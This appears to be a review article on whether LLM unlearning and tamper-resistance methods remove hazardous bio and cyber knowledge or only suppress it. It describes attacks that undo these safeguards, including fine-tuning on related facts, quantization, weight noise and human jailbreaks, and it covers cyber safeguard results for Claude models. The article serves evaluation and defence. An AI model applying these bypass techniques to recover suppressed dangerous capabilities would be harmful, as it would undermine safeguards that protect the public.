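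The definition only makes sense for answers that can't be worked out from other knowledge. For example, someone who knows roughly what the World Health Organization is can tell that it isn't a million years old, and removing the knowledge that makes this obvious would mean removing a great deal of history. It is also impossible to compute the mutual information for a real model, because that would require training it many times with different answers, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to recover the facts.

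### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

The test begins with a list of unrelated facts that the developer wants to remove, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone work out the others. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. The tester divides the facts at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$. The unlearning method targets both groups. An attacker then gets the model's weights after unlearning, along with the facts in $T$, and tries to recover the facts in $V$.

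If the method removed everything, the attacker has no source for the facts in $V$, because the weights no longer hold them and $T$ doesn't imply them. If the method only taught the model to withhold facts, training it to state those in $T$ may also stop it from withholding those in $V$. Any fact in $V$ that the model recovers after this training was therefore still in the weights.

Deeb and Roger express a developer's goal as finding the unlearning method $U^*$ that leaves the least for the best attacker:

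$$U^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{U}\ \max_{\text{Attack}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\left(\text{Attack}_T\left(U_{T\cup V}(\theta)\right)\right)\right]$$

Read from the inside out, the formula applies the method $U$ to the model using all the facts, modifies the result with an attack that uses only $T$, and measures accuracy on $V$. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over random ways of dividing the facts, and the maximum means the strongest possible attack determines the score. Deeb and Roger tried only one kind of attack, fine-tuning the model on $T$. Their results are therefore a lower bound on what a method left behind, and a stronger attack might recover more.

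Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training. One set consisted of twentieth-century events and their dates, one came from MMLU, and the third was a version of WMDP without near-duplicates or questions that tested a skill. Each test used 628 items for $T$ and 157 for $V$.

They tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on false statements, such as a wrong year for the king's accession. They unlearned from plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't do well just by blocking one phrasing of a fact. The main comparison included only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on material they were supposed to keep.

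Gradient difference and RMU both lowered accuracy on the unwanted facts, and training on false statements lowered it less. After retraining on $T$, accuracy on $V$ returned close to its original level with every method and every collection. Deeb and Roger summarise this with a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

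The original model goes through the same retraining because practice on multiple-choice questions can raise any model's score a little. The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods on facts from the original training.

If, for example, the unlearned model scored 0.60 after retraining and the original scored 0.65, the recovery rate would be 0.60/0.65, or 92%. But both models would get 0.25 by guessing. Subtracting this from both scores gives 0.35/0.40, or 87.5%.

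The correction matters more when the recovery rate is low. A model that had lost every fact would still score 0.25 on four-option questions by guessing. Its uncorrected recovery rate would be 0.25/0.65, or 38%, even though none of the knowledge had survived. With the same original accuracy of 0.65, the correction would lower Deeb and Roger's 88% to about 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

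When Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the material to be kept had fallen to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the dates. Retraining often worked even when they dropped the penalty for general damage, so the penalty can't have been the main reason these methods blocked knowledge instead of erasing it.

### Whether retraining teaches the facts again

$T$ and $V$ are meant to be independent, so retraining on $T$ should teach the model nothing about $V$. If they were not independent, the model could have lost the facts in $V$ and learned them again from $T$. Deeb and Roger tested the independence assumption with facts they had invented.

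The researchers generated random names, gave each a random birth year, and fine-tuned Llama 3 on them. As a control, they took a copy that had never seen the birth years, retrained it on the ones in $T$ and tested it on the ones in $V$. Its best score was 31.2%, about six points above guessing, which could easily be luck with so few questions. Retraining on some birth years therefore taught the model little or nothing about the others.

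The recovery rate was again high when they used RMU to unlearn the birthdays. This is the paper's cleanest result, because the model could not have learned the answers from the retraining or guessed them from general knowledge.

No such control exists for real facts, because every copy of Llama 3 was trained on text about the twentieth century. Whether the facts are independent of each other therefore depends on how carefully Deeb and Roger chose the questions. A model that has lost a date might still narrow it down from other history, and retraining might make it more likely to do so. Some of the 88% could have come from inference, but inference would have to be almost as accurate as recall to explain the whole figure.

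The result for the birthdays was very different with the other two methods, gradient difference and training on false statements. The recovery rate was below 35%, and guessing alone produces at least 25%, so almost nothing had come back. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning had added the birthdays only superficially, so further training could easily remove them. If they are right, unlearning benchmarks that first teach a model fictitious facts make some methods look better than they would on knowledge from the original training, which is where dangerous knowledge usually comes from.

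This negative result also makes the positive ones more convincing, because it shows that the test doesn't always find surviving knowledge. Two unlearning methods passed it on one collection of facts.

The retraining test is also sensitive to flaws in the data. In an earlier version of the birthday collection, a few names appeared more than once with different years, and retraining recovered the birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them, and the recovery after unlearning with gradient difference and false statements mostly disappeared. It isn't clear why a few duplicates mattered so much. Anyone who uses the test on dangerous knowledge will need to check the items as closely.

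The test could also miss knowledge that is still there. If unlearning hid each fact separately, retraining a model to state one might not bring back the others. To check for this, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew where the knowledge was. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Unlearning left the first half unchanged, so it still had to contain the birthdays. They also required the model to keep answering questions about other invented people, which encouraged unlearning to hide particular birthdays instead of all of them.

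After this treatment, the model scored 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on those it was supposed to keep. Retraining on some of the hidden ones quickly raised the score to 83%. So the test can find facts hidden by a fairly selective block, at least in an artificial case. It might still miss a block that used a different part of the model for each fact. Deeb and Roger don't claim that failing to recover knowledge proves it was removed.

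### When a block might be enough

Li and colleagues did not set out to defend against fine-tuning after unlearning. A company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning just before it offers a model to users, who then cannot retrain it. They acknowledge that relearning remains a problem for models with public weights.

Deeb and Roger agree that safety may only require knowledge to be hard enough to reach. They prefer removing it because nobody can try every prompt, so it is easy to overestimate how hard the knowledge is to reach. RMU, for instance, had resisted many automated attacks before people writing their own prompts got past it in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). An earlier method was supposed to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, but changing the format of the questions recovered some of the information.

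A company might still decide that a strong block is adequate for a model it hosts. But it would then be claiming that users can't reach the capability, which is weaker than claiming that the model no longer has it. The company's claim would depend on the weights staying private.

### Facts and practical skills

All these recovery figures concern knowledge that fits into a multiple-choice question. A retraining test needs facts that can't be inferred from one another, but practising a skill on one question helps with the next. For example, some WMDP cybersecurity questions require working out what input would make a short program return a certain value. A model that had truly lost this skill could relearn it from $T$ and then do well on $V$.

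Deeb and Roger therefore removed these questions, along with apparent duplicates. Their strict filter cut the 3,260 biosecurity and cybersecurity questions to 785, and they say most of the rejected questions would probably have been fine. But the skill questions had to be removed, and they are among the closest to what a hacker does. In the first release of WMDP, about half of the cybersecurity questions involved reading assembly code, program functions or network traffic. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of a capability that their test can't cover.

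A multiple-choice score is also weak evidence of how well a model could guide someone through a long task. Choosing the right answer from four is easier than producing it unprompted, and an attack can fail at any step. Suppose an attack required ten independent pieces of knowledge and the model had an 80% chance of supplying each one. It would then have only about an 11% chance of supplying all ten. A recovery rate of 88% therefore doesn't mean that 88% of the practical danger has returned.

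Conversely, removing what a fixed set of questions asks about could have very little effect on a model's score on an agentic test such as Cybench. The model might lose many facts about hacking tools and still be able to read code, notice mistakes and plan. If it had internet access, it could look up most of the missing facts.

### Whether newer methods do better

The experiments by Doshi and Stickland and by Deeb and Roger date from 2024, and the methods they tested are older. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, September 2026) compared twelve methods, including several that had appeared since then. On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers also retrained the unlearned models on 50 documents from the text they had been trained to forget, using the same amount of retraining each time so that the results are comparable.

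Before unlearning, the model averaged 57.0% on WMDP's biosecurity and cybersecurity questions. RMU lowered this to 29.4%, and Adaptive-RMU, a later variant, to about 26%. The model's score on the general MMLU questions fell much less, from 65.7% to 64.7% with RMU and to 61.4% with Adaptive-RMU. By the usual standard, these two methods had the best results.

Retraining also reversed the effects of RMU and Adaptive-RMU most completely. It raised RMU's score by 27.4 percentage points and Adaptive-RMU's by 30.2, returning both models to around 56 or 57%, almost exactly where they had been before unlearning. NPO, SimNPO and DPO, three methods adapted from preference training, had lowered the score less, so there was less to regain.

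Some models regained almost nothing with retraining, either because unlearning had damaged their general abilities or because it had barely changed their scores. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and a newer method called LoKU had reduced the WMDP score to about 25% and had done much the same to the general MMLU score. These models could no longer answer ordinary questions, and retraining raised their WMDP scores by at most 1.2 points. Three other methods had barely lowered the scores, so there was little to recover.

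A tester who looked only at how much knowledge came back would have ranked the wrecked models and the untouched ones as the most successful. Low recovery is evidence of removal only if the model first lost the hazardous knowledge and kept its other abilities. Even for the wrecked models, low recovery doesn't show that the knowledge was gone, because Ataee and Triantafillou deliberately used a small amount of retraining. They note that a stronger attack would recover more from every model.

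They also measured how much each method had changed the model internally, by comparing how strongly its predictions on hazardous text depended on each weight before and after unlearning. The models with larger changes tended to regain more. Part of this correlation is trivial, because a model that unlearning hadn't changed had nothing to regain. Still, a large internal change is not evidence that a method has removed anything.

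These results are weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's on whether retraining restored the knowledge or taught it again. The 50 documents came from the same material as the unlearning text, so they may have contained some of the answers. The wrecked models learned almost nothing from the same documents, but they are a poor control because models so damaged may not be able to learn much from anything.

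Another limit of the evidence is that nearly all of the retraining experiments used open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which are small by the standards of 2026. Ataee and Triantafillou also tested unlearning methods on the larger Qwen3-32B, but at the settings they used, RMU and most of the other methods barely changed its WMDP score, and they did not retrain it. The 2026 experiments with Gemma 4, in which models trained with gradient difference and RMU regained much of their biology score, suggest that the problem isn't confined to older models.

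Some of the work that Ataee and Triantafillou cite does bear on whether the knowledge was still there. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) found that a single step of fine-tuning could bring it back. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) found that quantization, which means storing a model's weights with less precision, restored knowledge that unlearning had supposedly erased. Companies often quantize a model to make it cheaper to run. Rounding the weights can't add knowledge to a model, so the knowledge must have been there all along.

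## Experiments in which the capability was harder to recover

Retraining doesn't always bring a capability back. In several experiments since 2024, models that scored low on questions about dangerous subjects still scored low after the kind of retraining that had undone RMU and similar methods. The strength of this evidence depends on what the method changed in the model and how hard anyone then tried to undo it.

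### Leaving the material out of training

The most thorough way to keep knowledge out of a model's weights is to never train the model on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full collection of text, and the others after removing documents about the biology most relevant to weapons.

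They filtered the training data in two stages. First, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data without further checks, which took almost no computation. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model trained to tell hazardous biology from other text. A stricter filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocklisted terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

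O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the test, because they found that a model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology, just by always choosing the longest answer. Random guessing would score about 25%. Doshi and Stickland's retrained models scored well above both figures, at 66% or more, but smaller recoveries on WMDP could partly be a return of test-taking habits. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models had guessed correctly from the answer options alone. They also made a version that never shows the model the options together, and instead compares the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

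On this second version, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strictly filtered model scored 24.4%, no better than guessing. On the repaired multiple-choice questions, they scored 43.0% and 35.4%. The filtered model's score on those questions was about ten points above chance, possibly because of remaining shortcuts or ordinary biology that the filter left in. Strict filtering lowered the model's MMLU score by less than two points.

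The researchers tried to undo the filtering by training the models for two passes over 24,453 papers on hazardous biology, which took up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The papers included sources that the WMDP question writers had used, so they contained many of the answers. The filtered models still substantially resisted this training, whereas earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

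A milder attack gives better evidence about whether the knowledge was there at all. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which they applied to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains a small correction that turns the model's activations on hazardous text away from their original direction. Before any retraining, the two methods gave similar results. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change.

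This provides the control that Doshi and Stickland's experiment lacked, a model trained without the hazardous material. The filtered models come from a different and weaker family, but their results suggest that such a model learns almost nothing from harmless text, which makes it even more likely that Doshi and Stickland's models had kept their knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues don't treat 300 million tokens as a high barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data could be harder to get, since Li and colleagues reported spending over $200,000 on WMDP's datasets and questions. O'Brien's team also used models far from the state of the art, training the unfiltered one only until it passed 50% on the original biology questions.

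The filter's terms came from the same collection of papers as the WMDP questions. The researchers also used the WMDP score as their target, so they measured the loss of knowledge that WMDP covers. A hazardous subject that neither the papers nor the questions cover could have stayed in the training data without affecting any of these scores.

### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data lacks certain facts but can still use them when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers, and asked each question with and without its abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. An attacker who has the right papers can therefore paste them into the prompt, and a model with a search tool may find them itself.

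Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model mostly stopped it from using hazardous text supplied in the prompt, even when the text contained the answer. Every tested combination of defences failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

The researchers point out that someone who can look up a passage can read it without a model's help. That is a fair answer for a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a long task, where a model might help by combining fifty passages into a plan. Filtering removed the memorised facts, which are only part of the dangerous capability, and didn't change the model's ability to work with facts. Filtering the training data therefore lets a developer claim that the model doesn't know certain things, but not that it can't help with them.

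Filtering also seems to work better for keeping out knowledge than for preventing unwanted behaviour. Other groups found that models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can catch, while a tendency to be rude or compliant can arise from almost any text.

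### Copying the behaviour into a new network

To filter a finished model's training data, a developer would have to train the model again, which is expensive. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheaper method. They first asked whether unlearning could ever succeed by correcting a model's outputs.

They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, which they call the oracle, on English alone. They wanted the first model to forget Korean and, ideally, behave exactly like the oracle. So they trained it to reproduce the oracle's next-token probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero. They gave a randomly initialised network the same training. Afterwards, all three models behaved almost identically.

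The researchers then trained each model on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle did, while the network that started from random weights learned at about the oracle's speed. The same thing happened with models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The models would have been hard to tell apart with ordinary questions because their outputs matched, yet one of them still held most of what it was supposed to have lost. This directly demonstrates that a perfect score on a behavioural test doesn't establish that a capability has been removed.

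It also suggests a remedy. A developer can apply any ordinary unlearning method, which only suppresses the capability, and then use distillation, training a fresh network (the student) to imitate the suppressed model (the teacher). In Kodama and colleagues' tiny networks, too, distillation did not pass the target capability to the student.

The student is trained only on the teacher's outputs. MaxEnt, one of the unlearning methods that Lee and colleagues used, trains the teacher to assign equal probability to every possible next token whenever it reads Korean. The teacher's weights may still encode which Korean word should come next, but these outputs don't reveal it. A student that starts with the teacher's weights inherits any such knowledge, but one that starts with random weights has none, and training it to match these outputs doesn't teach it any.

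The argument depends on the teacher's outputs revealing nothing about the suppressed capability. A narrowly suppressed teacher still explains the subject in conversation, and the student will learn from those explanations. A teacher that makes the right answer unusually improbable also reveals it, as Deeb and Roger's definition of removal implies. The arithmetic results fit this. The MaxEnt teacher still got 80% of additions and subtractions right, but only 1.3% of multiplications and divisions. A teacher suppressed with RMU got 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less robust than the MaxEnt teacher's, though still much better than unlearning alone.

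Distilling into a fresh network costs about as much as training one. To save some of that, Lee and colleagues damage the suppressed model instead of discarding it, and use the damaged copy as the student:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the weights after unlearning, and $N$ is random values like those normally used to start training. $\alpha$ sets how much of each weight to remove, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with both at 1 the network is entirely random. The student then learns from the undamaged teacher until it performs nearly as well on the material to be kept. More damage made the forgotten skill harder to recover but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80%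 as much compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

Even 60% of the cost of training a large model is a very large sum. But developers often distil a large model into a smaller one anyway, because the smaller one is cheaper to run. Lee and colleagues suggest unlearning the dangerous material just before that step.

The attacks on these models were serious, with ten different learning rates, and the reported result at every point was the best one for the attacker. But the attacks were short, at 500 steps and about 8 million tokens for Korean. The skills were also unusually separable, since a model can lose Korean and keep English far more easily than it can lose virology and keep medicine.

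The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. For the WMDP tests, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a model they had not trained, and had enough compute to distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google had used to train it. The student relearned hazardous material more slowly than its teacher, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the setting that had worked well for Korean and arithmetic, MMLU fell to 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the short distillation and expect a company with more computing power to do better, which is plausible, though nobody has yet shown it.

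### Keeping hazardous knowledge in parts that can be deleted

Developers cannot cleanly remove knowledge of a subject if it is spread through a model's weights, so some researchers try to control where the model stores it during training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes an early version of this approach. Normally, every training text can adjust every weight. With gradient routing, chosen texts adjust only a designated part of the network, which the developer can delete afterwards.

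In a model with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers routed 20 tokens connected with virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "PCR", to 80 dimensions in each of the first eight layers. They then removed the virology and retrained the model on virology text. Its loss on WMDP's hazardous biology papers was still 0.182 higher than before, against 0.032 on general educational text. This means the model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on average in the hazardous papers and 3% less in the general text. The damage was clearly greater in hazardous biology, but a 17% drop still leaves the model with much of its knowledge, and prediction loss doesn't measure which questions it could still answer.

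*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a refined version called selective gradient masking and compares it with two data filters. The weak filter drops articles classified as biology, and the strict one also drops medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general ability, masking left the model worse at predicting biology text than either filter did.

This seems to be partly because masking tolerates labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it as usual. The researchers found that under masking, even unlabelled biology text mostly adjusted the designated weights. Once the network starts storing biology in those weights, it tends to store further biology there too, and the developer deletes it along with the rest. As with filtering, a developer has to plan for masking before training and can't apply it to an existing model.

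### Several blocks in place of one

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary unlearning puts one shared block on everything it suppresses. That would explain Deeb and Roger's results, because retraining on some facts would remove the block for all of them. Layered unlearning tries to build several blocks, so that removing one leaves others in place.

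The method divides the unwanted material into parts, or folds, and works through them in stages. At stage $i$ of $k$ it computes

$$\theta_i=U\big(\theta_{i-1},\;F_1\cup\dots\cup F_i,\;R\cup F_{i+1}\cup\dots\cup F_k\big)$$

where $U$ is any ordinary unlearning method, the second item is what it should suppress and the third is what it should preserve. $R$ is the harmless material. With three folds A, B and C, the model first unlearns A while practising B and C, then unlearns A and B while practising C, and finally unlearns all three. The first stage can't use a general block on the subject, because the model has to go on answering questions about B and C.

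Qian and colleagues tested RMU on Zephyr-7B with WMDP questions. Like Deeb and Roger, they retrained the model on one fold and tested it on the others, but they used two kinds of retraining material, multiple-choice questions and plain text on the same subjects.

| Retrained on | Tested on | RMU, questions | RMU, plain text | Layered RMU, questions | Layered RMU, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
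| C | A | 43% | 50% | 26% | 36% |
| C | B | 39% | 44% | 34% | 42% |
| B | A | 41% | 48% | 31% | 44% |
| B | C | 46% | 48% | 50% | 54% |
| A | B | 41% | 45% | 40% | 49% |
| A | C | 45% | 49% | 50% | 54% |

Retraining on C with multiple-choice questions left accuracy on A at 26%, but retraining the same model on plain text raised it to 36% with text from C and 44% with text from B. A tester who had run only the first experiment would have concluded that A was gone. The protection works in only one direction. An attacker who has material from A recovers about as much of B and C as with ordinary RMU, or slightly more.

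Layered unlearning therefore improves a model's result on the retraining test, but Qian and colleagues, who invented the method, say that it adds more suppression. This is a partial example of what Deeb and Roger had worried about, that their test could miss knowledge hidden behind separate blocks. Qian and colleagues found the stronger attack on their method themselves. They add that the method is sensitive to its settings and hard to extend to many folds, since the model must learn to tell all the folds apart.

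### Training a model to resist retraining

Some developers train models against simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues did this with TAR, a method described in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In each round of training, they simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful material, then adjusted the original weights to make that attack less effective. After many rounds, such attacks should make little progress.

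Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues later found that small changes to the attack could overturn the robustness claimed for TAR and similar defences, whose first results had looked strong. Their paper, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, was presented at ICLR in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues cite it for the finding that TAR also damaged models' fluency and unrelated abilities.

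Lee and colleagues found the same fragility in RepNoise, a defence that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful material. RepNoise held up fairly well against several kinds of retraining, but it did much worse when the attacker first shrank all the weights by 5% and added a little noise, which takes a few lines of code.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, explain more precisely what such training can achieve. Fine-tuning on harmful material goes slowly where the loss slopes gently or where it is much steeper in some directions than in others. The usual measure of that unevenness is the condition number $\kappa$, the largest curvature divided by the smallest. In a simple textbook setting, the squared distance to the best weights after $t$ steps is at most

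$$\left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t}$$

times what it was at the start. With $\kappa = 10$, a hundred steps guarantee that almost nothing of the distance remains. With $\kappa = 10{,}000$, they guarantee a reduction of only 1%. Earlier work tried to protect models by raising $\kappa$. But the formula gives only a guaranteed minimum of progress, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, and an attacker may do much better if the slope at the starting point is steep.

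Their method, BECON, therefore also flattens the slope. At each training step it works out where one small harmful update would take the weights,

$$\theta_{\text{pert}}=\theta-\rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\rVert}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_H$ is the loss on harmful material, $\nabla\mathcal{L}_H$ its slope and $\rho$ the length of the step. The training loss then includes a penalty for how much that one update would have helped the attacker.

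They tested BECON as an addition to NPO, an unlearning method that Ataee and Triantafillou had also tried, on WMDP biology questions with Zephyr-7B. Both versions started near 26%. After three passes through the retraining material, the model with NPO alone had risen to 51%, while the one with BECON was still at 26%. With 60 retraining samples, the model with NPO alone scored 63% and the one with BECON scored 36%. BECON greatly limited the recovery, but 60 samples were enough to start weakening its effect. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with 24,453 papers.

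In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used a stronger attack and measured how often Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers after fine-tuning on harmful examples. This tests whether the model's refusals survive, and the model may have had the knowledge throughout, but it still shows what happens to such defences as the attack gets stronger. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after different numbers of passes through the data.

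| Passes | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

BECON appears almost completely resistant after five passes, but after 100 the three defences are within a few points of one another. An attacker can also weaken BECON without the extra time, since raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 moved its result from 1.0% to 34.3%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their method "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". Their theory predicts that more steps and larger steps both reduce the protection.

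### When the retraining test becomes the target

The retraining test is informative because suppressed knowledge usually comes back quickly. TAR and BECON train models specifically to prevent this quick recovery. Removing the knowledge would meet that objective, but so would leaving it in place and moving the weights to a flat region where the first few hundred steps of retraining make little progress. Passing the retraining test is therefore weaker evidence of removal when the developer has included simulated retraining in the training loss, just as passing a test suite is weaker evidence when the developer has fine-tuned on its questions.

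The invented example from earlier illustrates how training against a retraining test makes passing it weaker evidence. In that example, 196 models without the capability and 310 that still had it passed a varied set of held-out questions, so a model that passed had a 0.39 chance of lacking the capability. Suppose a retraining test exposes 90% of the 310 and none of the 196. A model that passes both tests then has a 0.86 chance of lacking the capability. If the developer has trained against the retraining test, so that it exposes only 20% of the capable models, the chance falls to 0.44, barely higher than with the questions alone.

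Such training may still be useful to a company that publishes a model's weights, because it can make misuse slower and more expensive. But the developer can't also cite the model's resistance to the simulated attack as evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Filtering and distillation do better on this point because no simulated attack was used to train those models, and their resistance is a by-product of how they were made. Some selection is still possible. Lee and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.6$ for their main comparison after seeing how different values held up against retraining, then used the same sort of retraining to compare their method with others. The effect is probably small relative to the gap they found between methods, but a new kind of attack would have been a cleaner test.

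As with test questions, the remedy is to keep some attacks out of every decision made during training. These held-out attacks have to differ from the others in more than their random seed. In these experiments, defences failed against a higher learning rate, a longer run, plain text in place of questions, and a little noise in the weights. A tester could vary all of these without knowing how the developer had trained the model. It helps if someone else designs the attacks, since people who build a defence tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they built it.

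A model that withstands all these attacks may still be vulnerable to one nobody has tried, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own filtered models. But the researchers also know what went into those models' training data, which is a second reason to believe that the knowledge is missing.

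## Reports on released models

For the experiments described so far, the researchers explained in detail what they had done to their models. Companies that sell access to large models publish much less about how they train them. Outsiders mostly rely on system cards, the long reports of test results that companies publish when they release a model.

### The cyber reduction in Claude Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.7 is the closest public case of a developer using training to lower a dangerous capability. When Anthropic released the model in April 2026, it mentioned in parentheses that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, or lower them while leaving other abilities intact. The week before, the company had said it would limit the release of its stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and try new cyber safeguards on weaker models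 first. Opus 4.7 was the first such model.

Neither the announcement nor the cyber section of the model's system card describes the method. Anthropic might have fine-tuned the model to do worse at hacking, left hacking tasks out of its reinforcement learning, or chosen between candidate models by their scores. A low score would mean something different in each case.

The table gives the main results from the system card, which 花叔 (2026) translated into Chinese as *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版*. In each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, the model gets a general description of a known flaw in open-source software and has to reproduce the flaw. In the Firefox test, the model gets a set of crashes from an old version of the browser and has to turn one into a working exploit, a program that lets an attacker run code.

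| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 35 of the 40 tasks | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox, full exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72.4% |

Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 to be roughly as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, slightly better on some tests and slightly worse on others. It had expected this because it had tried to reduce the capability.

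There is some evidence that the reduction had an effect. Opus 4.7 was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering. For example, it scored 71.1% on a difficult test of writing a compiler, while Opus 4.6 scored 65.8%. Hacking draws on many of the same skills, so without the reduction, its hacking would probably have improved too. In the UK AI Security Institute's test on a simulated corporate network, an early version of Opus 4.7 also completed fewer steps of the attack than Opus 4.6 had.

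Other results suggest the opposite. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 gained partial control in 45.2% of attempts, about twice as often as Opus 4.6 (22.8%). Cybench results can't resolve the disagreement because the models scored near the maximum. Opus 4.7 solved all 35 tasks at least once in ten tries, and Anthropic no longer considered the test informative for models this strong.

### What an untreated twin would add

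To measure the effect of the reduction, Anthropic would need to compare Opus 4.7 with a model that went through the same training without it. Opus 4.6 is an older model and Mythos Preview is a stronger one, so either could differ from Opus 4.7 in many ways unrelated to the reduction. The published scores don't show whether the comparison model would have scored 80% on CyberGym, which would mean the reduction lowered Opus 4.7's score by seven points, or 73%, which would mean it had no effect on the score.

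The twin would also have to be tested under the same conditions. Anthropic first reported a CyberGym score of 67% for Opus 4.6, which is the figure in *Section 3*, an online copy of the cyber section of Mythos Preview's system card. It later changed the settings of its testing software to bring out more of the models' ability, and the score rose to 74%. Comparing Opus 4.7's 73% with the old figure would have suggested that its hacking had improved by six points. In the Firefox test, the share of attempts in which Opus 4.7 gained at least partial control was ten points lower when Anthropic reported it again in May. Differences of this size between models are therefore weak evidence about the effects of training unless the models were tested identically.

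Even a large gap between Opus 4.7 and a twin would not show whether Opus 4.7 had lost the ability to write exploits. To find out, Anthropic would need to fine-tune a copy of Opus 4.7 on a few good examples of exploit writing and see how quickly it caught up with the twin. The cyber section of the card includes neither a twin nor a retraining test like this.

Anthropic guards against some forms of suppression in its tests for chemical and biological weapons. According to 花叔's translation, it runs the automated tests on several snapshots of the model from different points in training, and on "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests, then reports the highest score. One snapshot that shows the capability is therefore enough to raise the reported result, even if the others score low. This method can also reveal an ability that later training suppressed, if one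 of the snapshots predates the suppression. Anthropic does not describe doing this for the cyber tests, where it would have been most useful for judging the reduction.

In the AI Security Institute's test, Opus 4.7 did not get all the way through a simulated network, but its best attempt covered steps that would take a human expert about five hours. The institute called this result a lower bound and warned against concluding that the model couldn't attack a small company with weak security. It thought more attempts or a larger computing budget might have been enough for a complete attack.

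### The same weights with and without safeguards

Anthropic released the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, six weeks later. The cyber section of that model's *System Card* (2026) does not mention any reduction, but it reports several scores both with and without the company's safeguards. The safeguards are classifiers that read the model's activations during a conversation and block the conversation if they detect certain kinds of hacking. By default, they block exploit writing but not the search for software flaws, which is common in legitimate work.

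| Test | Opus 4.7, off | Opus 4.7, on | Opus 4.8, off | Opus 4.8, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 73.1% | 7.1% | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| Firefox, full exploits | 1.2% | 0% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 35.2% | 0% | 68.8% | 0% |

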